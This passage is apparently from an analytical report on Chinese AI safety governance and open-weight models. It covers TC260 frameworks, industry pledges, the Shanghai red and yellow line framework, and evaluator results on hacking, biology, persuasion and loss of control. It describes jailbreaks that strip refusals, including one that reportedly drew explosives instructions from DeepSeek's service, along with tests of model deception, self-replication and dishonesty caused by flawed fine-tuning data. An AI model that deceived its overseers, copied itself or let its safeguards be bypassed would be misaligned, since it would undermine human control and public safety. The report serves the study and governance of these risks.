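In the second edition, TC260 goes further on weapons, warning of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Here "loss of control" means dangerous knowledge spreading to people who should not have it, not an AI system escaping its operators. Sheehan and Singer read the passage as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably gives it knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

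They also count weapons misuse among the ways the second edition widened its coverage, which overstates the change because TC260 had already warned about non-experts and weapons in 2024. The newer part is the explanation of how extremists might get the knowledge. TC260 pointed to retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant ones to the model to use in its answer.

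Retrieval weakens the measure that TC260 proposed. Sheehan and Singer quote a recommendation to exclude sensitive weapons data from training, in nearly the same words as clause 4.1.2(c) of the 2024 edition. A model with retrieval can still read such data when it answers a question. The operator of a closed service can at least refuse to process these documents, but someone running an open model can connect it to any documents they like. That person still has to find the documents, and instructions don't supply the materials or laboratory skill needed to follow them, so the added danger depends on how much the model helps with the difficult steps.

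### Control over AI systems

TC260 also gave more space to AI that escapes human control. It added an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI and put human control first among them. It said people should have a control system at critical stages of an AI system so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, it recommended "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control".

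In an explanation of the second edition, Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, called its discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates. He wrote, as quoted by Sheehan and Singer, that it brought existential risks into policy considerations. The 2024 text already covered this risk, as it did weapons. The practical change is in the measures, which now include ways to stop a system in any sector, not only emergency controls for key sectors.

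A developer of open weights could build a circuit breaker into the software it publishes, but users can run the weights with other software, so each operator needs its own working circuit breaker. TC260's recommendation is therefore reasonable advice for a Chinese hospital that installs an open model, but it does almost nothing to stop an operator who wants to keep a model running.

### The two editions compared

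The clause numbers in the table refer to the 2024 edition. The 2025 entries come mainly from passages that Sheehan and Singer quote, but the cause of loss of control comes from Geopolitechs. Where TC260 named no party to carry out a measure, the table lists one that could and marks it "by implication."

| Risk named | Edition | Cause given | Measure proposed | Party responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
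| Inherited flaws | 2024, 3.2.1(e) | Companies fine-tune or re-engineer foundation models that contain flaws | Protection against tampering; review of developers' responsibility statements | Service providers for the review; developers, providers and users together for the rest |
| Inherited flaws | 2025 | Defects in open base models spread and grow as others build on them | Stronger assessment of how flaws spread | None named |
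| Criminal use | 2024, 3.2.2(b) | AI teaches criminal techniques, hides illegal acts and makes tools for crime | Limits on services; tracing of end use | Service providers, by implication |
| Criminal use | 2025 | Open foundation models make malicious models easier to train | Stronger assessment of how flaws spread | None named |
| Weapons | 2024, 3.2.2(c) | AI reduces the skill that non-experts need | Limits on services; tracing of end use; separately, no weapons data in training | Service providers and developers, by implication |
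| Weapons | 2025 | Weapons knowledge spreads, including through retrieval | No weapons data in training | Developers, by implication |
| Loss of control | 2024, 3.2.4(c) | Future AI copies itself, gathers resources and seeks power | Emergency controls in key sectors | Operators in those sectors, by implication |
| Loss of control | 2025 | AI becomes self-aware and escapes human control | Human final authority; circuit breakers | Operators, by implication |
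| Interrupted supplies | 2024, 3.1.3(c) | Foreign export restrictions | Open-source release; joint development; more varied suppliers | The authorities, guiding industry |

### Grading the risk of a released model

The 2024 edition contained only a general recommendation to classify and grade AI systems by their features, functions and uses. In 2025 TC260 introduced a method of grading risk by three factors, which SESEC lists as the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of application. The method assigns one of five risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious. TC260 kept the grading principles as an appendix to its 2026 edition.

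Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer give a formula for combining the factors, and Sheehan and Singer describe the system as relatively high-level, so any worked example involves some guesswork. Suppose a Chinese laboratory publishes the weights of a model that can plan long tasks, write working software and operate other programs. Every copy has the same high level of intelligence, but the other two factors depend on who downloads the model.

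| Use of the model | What could go wrong | Scale | Plausible grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A town library suggests books to readers | A poor recommendation | A few hundred people | Low |
| A bank drafts replies to customers, which staff check | Financial loss, leaked personal data | Millions of customers | Moderate or considerable |
| A power company lets the model switch equipment without approval | Blackouts, deaths | A whole region | Major or extremely serious |
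| A criminal group removes the refusals and searches for software flaws | Break-ins at many organisations | One small group of users | Unclear |

The first three grades would help the organisations concerned decide how much protection they need. The laboratory could not have worked out these grades on the day of release, because it did not know about the library, the bank or the power company.

If scale means the number of people using a system, the criminal group's use is tiny, although it may harm many people. For the method to handle misuse sensibly, the grade would have to reflect the number of people harmed. The group also will not grade itself, so the method could restrain it only if someone had already applied it to the model.

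A useful grade for a release would need evidence about what the model adds to an attacker's abilities, which the three factors do not directly include. Grading the release by its expected use would overlook criminal use. If the laboratory graded by the worst plausible use, almost every capable general model would be at or near the top, because somebody could connect any of them to dangerous equipment.

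TC260's later work supports the reading that the method grades uses of AI, not models. According to SESEC, its planned grading standard is titled *Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*. Its draft guide of January 2026 asks each organisation to grade its own uses. The second edition also invites regulators to adapt the grades to their own sectors. A health or energy regulator can do this for hospitals or power stations, but no sector regulator is an obvious choice to grade a general model that anyone can download.

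### Does the second edition point to limits on release?

Sheehan and Singer argue that the second edition shows growing concern about the abuse of open models and could preview technical standards and possibly regulations, but they do not predict limits on releasing weights. To limit release, TC260 or a ministry would have to write a standard specifically for open models, apply it before release instead of at deployment, and make it binding or persuade companies to follow it voluntarily.

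TC260's recommendations can become binding quickly. Clause 5.2 of the first edition proposed standards for visible and hidden labels on AI output, and a mandatory standard on both took effect a year later, although the deep synthesis rules of 2023 already required labelling. Clause 5.1 proposed registering systems above a capability threshold, which was closer to a control on powerful models, but the filing rules did not adopt this proposal. The contrast fits Sheehan and Singer's view that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding rules so far.

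Sheehan and Singer also consider whether TC260 wrote the second edition mainly for foreign readers, in which case the warnings would be weaker evidence of coming rules. TC260 published both editions with an official English translation, and an expert quoted by China Daily presented the second as a response to international concepts such as trustworthy AI. Sheehan and Singer think the main audience is domestic, because the first edition led to Chinese standards and officials released the second at a national cybersecurity event rather than waiting for the United Nations General Assembly the following week. Their argument is persuasive about the framework as a whole, but it cannot show which of the nearly thirty risks officials plan to act on.

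Other readers of the second edition give open models less prominence. Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, compared the three editions in an interview, CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), and named the principles for trustworthy AI and the risks to employment and ethics as the second edition's additions. Geopolitechs sees the annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence while it holds back from new binding laws. On that reading, a warning in the framework may be a substitute for a rule rather than a first step towards one.

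TC260 is also unlikely to have wanted a general limit on open release, because it has supported open source. Geopolitechs lists "open-source and supply chain security" together among the second edition's governance measures. In 2024 TC260 dealt with the supply chain by recommending more open-source release, and it would probably have said so if it had decided to discourage release instead. Sheehan and Singer also say the government generally supports open models. A call to make open source more secure is consistent with that support and would still allow restrictions on a few very capable models.

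The second edition is thus good evidence that Chinese officials and technical experts had recognised the misuse of open models by September 2025, but weak evidence that they meant to restrict publication. If its sentence on assessment led to a standard, the standard would most likely require tests for inherited flaws. It could apply to the companies that deploy open models, as the existing rules do, or to developers before release.

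The framework can affect developers without becoming a standard. Wen told CCTV News that it is not mandatory, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they judge companies. A laboratory that published a model without checking for flaws would not break any rule by ignoring the second edition. But if criminals or a faulty derivative caused a serious incident, officials could point out that TC260 had already publicly described the risk.

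## December 2024 to 2025: industry pledges and the first Chinese frontier risk framework

TC260 wrote its framework for everyone who builds or uses AI, but two other documents from the same period mainly concern the companies that train models. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of safety pledges, which mention open source in half a sentence. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to deploy. Concordia AI and Z.ai added rules for open weights in November 2026.

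### The pledges of December 2024

CAICT drafted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments and issued them through the China AI Industry Alliance (2024). The 17 signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, and the start-ups DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai). (AGORA's English list translates DeepSeek's Chinese name literally, as "Beijing DeepQuest".) Moonshot AI, which publishes the Kimi models, did not sign. The companies describe the commitments as industry self-regulation.

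| Pledge | What the signatories promise | Effect on a downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Name a leader and a team for safety; define "realistic" risk baselines; take "appropriate" measures for open source | Each company decides |
| Testing | Have red teams, who attack a model to find its faults, test it before each release or update | Applies before the weights go out |
| Data | Detect poisoned training data; encrypt user data and control access to it | Checks on training data help every user; the rest protects the company's own service |
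| Infrastructure | Run penetration tests; prepare for security incidents | Covers the company's systems, not those of people who download the model |
| Transparency | Explain a model's abilities, limits and risks in its documentation or service agreement | Documentation can accompany the weights |
| Research | Study risks in new fields such as agents and robots, and share the findings | Indirect |

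In the first pledge, companies commit to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". The commitments do not define which measures are appropriate, and they do not mention weights. DeepSeek could satisfy the pledge by attaching a page of warnings to a model or by keeping a dangerous model private.

The testing pledge could do more, because a developer's best chance to find a dangerous ability in an open model is before publication. But the signatories promise to prioritize general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These tests would show whether a model is reliable enough for a hospital or a bank, but not necessarily how much it could help someone write attack software after removing its refusals. The companies also do not promise to withhold a model that does badly.

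In its January 2026 report, CAICT acknowledged that open models need a different approach, because harm from open-source AI arises through a complicated chain of developers and users, which makes simple back-end protections hard to apply. The report's advice to developers covers the choice of models, training data, safety training and testing, but includes no condition for publishing weights.

### How the pledges compare with Seoul

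The Chinese pledges resemble the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had announced with leading AI companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, although the organisers had approached others. He finds similar and sometimes identical language in the two texts, which both include red-teaming, openness about what models can and cannot do, and internal safety teams. He thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, and that China often starts a domestic version of an idea before it joins an international effort.

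The Seoul and Chinese pledges differ most on what a company should do after a bad test result. According to the trade news site PYMNTS, the Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks and to avoid models whose risks they could not adequately mitigate. Singer says the aim is for companies to set red lines for worrying capabilities and plan what they will do if a model crosses one. The Chinese signatories promised "realistic safety risk baselines" but stated no consequence for exceeding them.

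This difference is large for open weights. A Seoul signatory that found a serious risk it could not reduce would have to hold the model back to keep its promise, whether it planned to sell access or publish the weights. A company that signed only the Chinese text could publish the same model after testing it and describing the risk in the documentation. Zhipu signed both, so its commitment was stricter than DeepSeek's or Alibaba's.

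### The second version

In July 2025 CAICT, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes released the China AI Safety Commitments Framework at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. ITHome reported that the framework built on the 2024 pledges and added international cooperation and the prevention of risks from frontier AI. Frontier AI usually means the most capable general models.

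*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes one of the additions, a promise to strengthen the assessment of risks from "the abuse of AI systems in frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios. The paper interprets this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. The promise comes closer to addressing the dangers of open release than anything in the 2024 text. But a company could make the assessment and still publish its model's weights, because the quoted promise sets no level of risk at which it would have to stop.

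According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, DeepSeek was absent from the second round. The original pledges still gained signatories, and CAICT counted 22 by January 2026.

### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (here called "the Shanghai framework" to distinguish it from TC260's). It goes much further than the pledges on what to do about a dangerous model. The framework is voluntary, and the two organizations offer it as an example for other developers to adopt.

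The authors sort risks into four broad categories: misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks. In Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report on tests of existing models, researchers at the laboratory examined seven more specific areas:

- Three concern what people could do with a model: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and persuasion or manipulation.
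- Three concern a model acting against its operators' wishes: uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, and self-replication, in which an AI agent copies its own weights and code to other machines without supervision.
- One is collusion, in which several agents cooperate, for example to commit fraud. The laboratory treats it as a systemic risk.

The framework sets two kinds of threshold for each area. A red line marks an outcome defined as unacceptable. A yellow line is an early warning, defined by a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome. To write the scenarios, developers consider the deployment environment (where and under what controls the model runs), the threat source (who or what might cause harm) and the enabling capability (what the model must be able to do for the harm to occur).

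One biological red line, for instance, is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework pairs it with tests such as WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks. The tests don't measure this real-world effect, so somebody has to judge how much a model with a given score would lower the barriers, bearing in mind that a good textbook also lowers them a little.

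The idea of a yellow line had already appeared in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper arguing that AI safety should advance in step with capability. The paper proposed the line as a complement to policies such as Anthropic's, which tie stronger safeguards to greater capability. Models below the line would need only basic testing, and those above it would need more rigorous safety measures.

The thresholds divide models into three zones. Developers can deploy a green model routinely while monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Developers should suspend development, deployment or both for a red model until they have reduced the risk.

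### What the framework recommends for open weights

The summary of these rules in Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 report has no separate condition for publishing weights and uses the same zones for open and closed models. A developer with a model in the yellow zone could reasonably conclude that posting its weights for anyone to copy is not "controlled deployment". But this is not explicit in the summary, and a developer that wanted to publish could argue that more refusal training and better documentation were enough.

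The laboratory was still using the first version in February 2026, when it tested newer models for an update of its report, also titled *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). Version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework followed in July 2026. Its measures for yellow models include checks on customers' identities, filters on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where a model runs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that all of these depend on the developer controlling access. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote it for Concordia AI and Z.ai in November 2026 as a companion to version 2.0, and they say that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

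The companion keeps the red and yellow lines of version 2.0 but changes the decision that follows:

| Zone | General rule, July 2025 | Rule for open weights, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Publish the full weights, with documentation and a way to receive reports of problems, if the risk is acceptable both for the model and for altered versions of it |
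| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Restrict or stage the release: weights for vetted researchers, access for particular uses, or an API while the developer decides about the weights |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk falls | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate again; if the weights are already public, rely on hosting sites and others who handle the copies |

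The condition in the green row is the most demanding change because it requires a developer to consider an "uncensored" copy of its model as well as the version it intends to publish. Tse and colleagues say that testing the model after hostile fine-tuning is necessary before open release. They also want auditors to have full access to the weights.

Tse and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for open models as well, because people can use them without going through a provider's filters or account checks. Release also makes a model available to every kind of user at once, from people who run published jailbreaks to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. Tse and colleagues accept that modifying the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits who can do it. But one skilled team can remove the safeguards and upload the modified model for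 everyone else.

Tse and colleagues weigh this against societal resilience, their term for how well a society can withstand the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the danger from the model, its users and its uses exceeds what society can absorb. Open models can improve resilience by giving defenders better tools. They want developers to judge these factors together but give no formula for doing so. Their account also assumes a "receiving society", which is difficult to identify for a model that people in every country can download.

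A harder problem is what to compare a new model with. Tse and colleagues say that a model adds little risk if it only repeats abilities already cheap and available elsewhere, so they would reserve the strictest testing for releases that exceed the best closed models and allow lighter checks for those well below them. Most Chinese open models trail the best closed ones, so their developers could often argue that they don't need the strictest testing. But criminals can't freely use an ability that exists only in a closed model, because the provider can refuse them. A company that always stayed a little behind could also publish steadily more dangerous models, each of which looked acceptable when released. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases add up and ask developers to review the thresholds periodically, but they set no interval or limit.

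They also leave loss of control out of their list of risks, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. This is defensible as a claim about how likely a model is to misbehave, but it overlooks the difficulty of shutting down copies on thousands of separate machines. The red lines that can suspend a release do still include loss of control.

### From a test score to a release decision

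Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou wants to publish the weights of a large general model it has trained. It is worried about biological risks, so it writes a scenario for its yellow line in which someone with modest laboratory training uses the model to work out why a dangerous experiment keeps failing. Shanghai AI Lab tests a related ability by asking models to find errors in laboratory protocols. The Hangzhou laboratory decides that a score of 60% on such a test, a figure invented for this example, would count as an early warning.

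The model scores 35% with its refusals in place because it declines many of the questions. If the laboratory planned to offer the model only through its own API, with filters and account checks, it could reasonably argue for green.

Before it can publish the weights, the developer has to test the model again in the form an attacker might use. Its staff remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it on biology papers and give it the tools a well-funded group would have. The score rises to 70%, above the yellow line.

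The laboratory then runs the best existing open model through the same process, and it scores 45%. If it had also scored about 70%, the new release would add little, and the laboratory might still justify publishing. The laboratory also considers other defences, such as whether companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. Because some suppliers may not, it does not count on this screening and puts the model in the yellow zone.

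Under the November 2026 rules, the developer can offer the model through an API, give the weights to vetted biosecurity researchers, or both. It shouldn't post the weights publicly yet. More refusal training would be a poor way to prepare for public release, since fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo it. Attempts to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge have also failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, according to research that Tse and colleagues cite. Removing the hazardous material from the training data lasts longer, but it requires retraining the model.

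If the laboratory does this and the new version scores 48% after the same attack, the laboratory can classify the model as green and publish the weights, provided it finds no other serious risk. If reviewers had concluded that the first version could guide an amateur through making a dangerous agent, that version would have crossed the red line, and the laboratory should have suspended the release.

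The decision may turn out to be wrong if, a year later, someone finds a better way to fine-tune the published model and pushes its score well past 60%. The laboratory could warn people and ask hosting sites to remove the altered version, but it could not effectively return the original to the yellow zone.

In this example, the laboratory itself writes the scenario, chooses the score and decides whether other models make its own less dangerous. Outside auditors could challenge those choices, but neither the companion nor the Shanghai framework can force a developer to give them access.

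### Who has complied, and who checks

In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed how they had carried out the industry pledges. CAICT counted 43 examples in its 2026 report, including safety team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency plans. If every company had reported one example for each of the six pledges, there would have been 108. CAICT describes the 43 as typical practices, so the companies may have done more than they disclosed.

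The companies were reporting on themselves. CAICT suggests that the industry could use testing in controlled environments and cooperation with third parties to ensure that disclosures are true and the measures work. ITHome also listed testing among the next steps for the July 2025 text. CAICT is well placed to organise such checks, but it may hesitate to criticise companies that have signed because it wants more to join.

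CAICT's examples suggest that Chinese practice was weak on limits for frontier risk. To illustrate safety baselines, CAICT cites Alibaba's rules on personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property. For a limit on frontier risk, it cites an American company, OpenAI, whose policy requires stronger safeguards before it deploys models with highly dangerous capabilities. CAICT may have chosen the best-known case, but a Chinese company that had published a comparable limit would have been an obvious example for a report on Chinese industry.

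AI Frontiers also found patchy compliance with the Seoul commitments worldwide and said that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their pledges. Z.ai has since come closer by helping to write the November 2026 companion, though that document gives no test scores at which Z.ai would withhold one of its own models. Tse and colleagues cite the company's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release because security partners tested it before Z.ai published the weights. DeepSeek missed the second round of Chinese pledges but adopted its own release policy in December 2026.

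Shanghai AI Laboratory has published test results as well as a framework, but in 2025 it tested only models that other developers had already made available. Of the 18 models, 13 had open weights and five were closed. None crossed a red line, but most fell in the yellow zone for persuasion, so at least five of the open models must have been in that zone. Under the rules of November 2026, a yellow result would have called for a restricted or staged release, but anyone could already download the open models by the time they were tested.

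Concordia AI also measures models against risk thresholds. It launched the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform on 19 July 2026, and in August it reported in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that several models had crossed a key threshold. Like Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI cannot require companies to submit models for testing before release.

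## 2025 and 2026: what Chinese evaluators have measured in open models

A developer can apply yellow and red lines only if somebody measures how dangerous its models are. Since 2025 Chinese laboratories and institutes have tested many open-weight models for this purpose. The best open models matched or beat closed ones on some public tests of hacking and biology and fell well behind on others. The Chinese open models also tended to refuse fewer harmful requests. None of the misuse results below comes from a model that testers had retrained to help an attacker, so the tests leave out much of what distinguishes open release from a closed service.

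### How the evaluators tested

Shanghai AI Laboratory ran the broadest tests. Its July 2025 report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, compared open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and the French company Mistral with closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Researchers ran most of the open models on the laboratory's own machines, so no provider's filters screened the questions or answers, but the refusals trained into the weights remained.

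The researchers accessed the closed models through their makers' APIs, where filters may have been active. They also used APIs for DeepSeek's two models and the largest Llama. DeepSeek's R1, the strongest open model in the study, may therefore have had a layer of protection that a downloaded copy lacks.

The laboratory's February 2026 update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covers 13 newer models, seven of them open, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. The researchers repeated the tests on cyberattacks, persuasion and loss of control, but not those on biology and chemistry. They stopped adding models on 31 January 2026, so the results do not cover later releases such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

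Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform scores models from 15 developers around the world on public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and tracks the scores over time. Concordia AI summarised the first edition, for the third quarter of 2025, in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*.

| Evaluator | Models | Areas tested | Provider's filters | Harmful fine-tuning |
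|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | 18, of which 13 open | Cyber, biology, chemistry, persuasion, loss of control, collusion | Absent for most open models; possible for DeepSeek's, the largest Llama and all closed models | None in the cyber and biology tests |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, February 2026 | 13, of which 7 open | Cyber, persuasion, loss of control | Not stated for the cyber tests | Only with flawed data, to study deception |
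| Concordia AI, third quarter of 2025 | Models from 15 developers | Cyber, biology, chemistry, loss of control | Not stated in its summary | None mentioned in its summary |

### Cyberattacks

The laboratory's main hacking test in 2025 was CyBench, a set of 40 puzzles from professional security competitions. In each puzzle, the model has to break into a system or decipher a file to find a hidden string of text. The researchers gave each model a Linux computer with hacking tools and internet access. Each model had one run at each puzzle, with up to 30 messages and three guesses.

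The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 solved 25% of the puzzles, more than any other model. OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each solved 22.5%. That is ten puzzles against nine, which is too small a difference to rank the models after a single run. The laboratory also left out stronger closed models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so R1 had drawn level with mid-range closed models and not necessarily with the best. (The laboratory's written conclusions credit the older DeepSeek-V3 with 25% and R1 with 7.5%, but its table and charts put R1 ahead.)

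Most of the puzzles the models solved were easy for people. For all but two, the fastest human team in the original competition had needed less than 11 minutes. Alibaba's open Qwen3-32B, which is small enough to run on a single powerful machine, solved one of the two exceptions, which had taken people 132 minutes.

The researchers proposed that a model should enter the yellow zone for assisted hacking once it solves more than 40% of CyBench. Every model in the July 2025 report scored below that line, and the laboratory placed them all in the green zone, but it could not rule out that the most advanced models had already crossed the line. Concordia AI's monitoring soon supported that caution, finding that the top CyBench score had risen from 25% to 40% within a year. That is exactly the laboratory's proposed limit, though the two organisations may have set up the test differently. Concordia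 AI also says that the most capable models are mostly closed.

Competition puzzles usually isolate one skill, and the tester knows that each one has a solution. The laboratory therefore also uses PACEbench, in which a model attacks copies of real software with known vulnerabilities. The 2026 version has 32 environments of four kinds:

- 17 contain a single vulnerable machine.
- Seven contain several machines, and in most of these some machines have no known flaw, so the model must work out which to attack.
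- Five require the model to break into one machine and use it to reach others.
- Three protect the target with an up-to-date web firewall.

A model gets five attempts at each and needs to succeed only once. The final score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the second and third groups than to the others. The laboratory proposes a warning line of 0.5.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score in February 2026, at 0.335, followed by GPT-5.2 at 0.280. The highest-scoring open model, GLM-4.7, scored 0.166, roughly level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro (0.161) and ByteDance's closed Doubao model (0.170), and a little behind Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max (0.190). MiniMax-M2.1 scored 0.153. Kimi K2, the largest open model in the test, scored 0.063.

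One result for an open model, MiniMax-M2.1, is in doubt. According to the laboratory's table, MiniMax-M2.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each got past one of the three firewalls, but according to the accompanying text, no model got past any of them. If the text is right, MiniMax's overall score falls to about 0.085, roughly half of GLM-4.7's. If the table is right, an attacker could already download a model that had got past a type of firewall companies use. The laboratory would need to publish the logs or correct one of the two statements to settle this.

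No model completed the longest attack, which required breaking into one network and moving on to a second. In 2025 the laboratory also found that closed models performed better than open ones when the test mixed harmless machines with vulnerable ones. Open models were therefore closest to closed ones on short, well-defined tasks and further behind on tasks that resemble real break-ins.

### Biology and chemistry

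In biology, some of the laboratory's tests measure what a model knows or can do, and others measure how often it refuses to help. A single "safety score" can hide this difference. The table gives the July 2025 results for seven models as percentages, with human experts' scores where these exist.

| Model | Weights | Errors found in lab protocols (BioLP-Bench) | Multiple-choice protocol questions (ProtocolQA) | Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | Harmful biology requests refused (SOSBench) |
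|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | Open | 20.9 | 76.9 | 86.3 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | Open | 11.4 | 48.1 | 84.4 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | 18.9 | 63.0 | 83.4 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 12.0 | 45.4 | 85.1 | 57.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 30.3 | 73.2 | 87.1 | 95.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 37.0 | 69.4 | 85.2 | 64.6 |
| o4-mini | Closed | 45.1 | 64.8 | 87.7 | 74.8 |
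| Human experts | | 38.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | |

On ProtocolQA, R1 came within about two points of the human experts and beat every closed model. On BioLP-Bench, the other protocol test, it scored less than half as much as o4-mini, which did better than the experts. R1 may have done worse on BioLP-Bench because the model must find the mistake in a procedure by itself, whereas ProtocolQA is multiple choice. Someone whose experiment has failed has no list of answers to choose from, so BioLP-Bench is probably the better guide to how much R1 could help.

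WMDP-Bio no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. All 18 models beat the human baseline, set by two experts without reference material. Even Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.5%, although it solved none of the CyBench puzzles and only 8.9% of BioLP-Bench. The high scores show that models of every size have learned textbook knowledge of hazardous biology, but not that a small model could guide someone through laboratory work.

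The refusal scores differ far more. SOSBench's biology section has 600 requests about infectious and parasitic diseases, written to resemble plausible misuse. The Chinese open models refused about 13% to 50% of them, and the closed models refused 56% to 96%. The refusal rates of Meta's Llama models, which are also open, overlapped with those of the closed models, so openness alone does not explain the gap. The closed models' figures could also include requests that a provider's filter blocked before they reached the model.

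Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, had no consistent effect on refusals. Qwen3-32B refused 79% of a separate set of openly harmful questions with its reasoning mode off and 36% with it on, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more of the SOSBench requests when it reasoned.

The laboratory concluded that it could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, and that any stronger claim would need detailed study of how an attack might happen. Concordia AI found similar weaknesses in a wider group of models. Only 15% refused more than 80% of the SOSBench biology requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. In chemistry, 30% refused more than 80% of harmful requests, and scores for knowledge relevant to chemical weapons had risen only slightly in a year.

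Concordia AI judged open and closed models generally comparable in capability and safety, except in biology, where open models scored "notably lower". It does not specify whether this means capability, safety or both. The Shanghai results suggest both, since the Chinese open models were worse at finding errors in protocols and refused less often. Lower capability is reassuring for someone worried about open release, and a lower refusal rate matters less because users can remove the refusals anyway.

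### Persuasion and loss of control

In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory found most models in the yellow zone for persuasion. For its 2026 update, it measured how far newer models could shift the opinions of other AI models in conversation, and found that the newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier generations. It also developed a training method that cut these shifts by up to 62% without reducing general ability. The method seems to make a model harder to persuade. That could protect an AI agent that reads manipulative text, but it would not stop someone from using a downloaded model to manipulate people.

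In the loss-of-control tests of 2025, no model reached the yellow zone for uncontrolled AI research, and most stayed in the green zone for deception and self-replication. Several reasoning models were in the yellow zone for deception, self-replication or both. The researchers ran these tests in controlled settings, so a yellow result means a model showed a worrying tendency under test, not that it escaped anyone's control.

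Researchers found in 2026 that if as little as 1% to 5% of the fine-tuning data was flawed, a model could become dishonest in unrelated areas. China's filing standard rejects a source of training data when more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. The two percentages measure different things, since the standard also requires companies to filter the remaining data and the flawed examples in the experiment need not have been illegal. Even so, a company that fine-tunes an open model could follow the data rules carefully and still produce a less honest derivative without knowing it.

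The laboratory also found that adding safety reminders to an agent's instructions gave only superficial protection against bad habits the agent picked up while working. Concordia AI relies on the MASK honesty test as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model might misrepresent what it can do. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100, and 30% scored below 50. Concordia AI's risk index for loss of control rose by 50% in a year, more than its indices for the other three areas.

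### DeepSeek's evaluation of R1

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a Chinese developer publishing safety results for its own open model. It released R1 in January 2025 and described it in a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature* on 17 September. Tse and colleagues cite this kind of peer review as an example of good documentation for open models.

DeepSeek reports in its technical papers that jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals) succeeded up to three times as often on its model as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI, according to *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, an article by the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. DeepSeek says a "risk control system" solves the problem.

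That system does not come with the weights, so the higher jailbreak rate applies to a downloaded copy. The protection may also be weak on DeepSeek's own service. Staff at the China Media Project used a simple jailbreak that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier, and the website gave them instructions for making explosives, poisons and drugs.

Tse and colleagues cite the *Nature* paper to show why a comparison at the time of release is not enough. A jailbroken reasoning model gives more usable help than a weaker model would, and later fine-tuning can erode its protections further. A jailbreak rate captures neither effect because it records only how often jailbreaks succeed, while the harm also depends on how good the answers are. DeepSeek deserves credit for publishing an unfavourable number, but it appeared eight months after the weights, too late to influence the decision to release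 them.

### CAICT and other institutes

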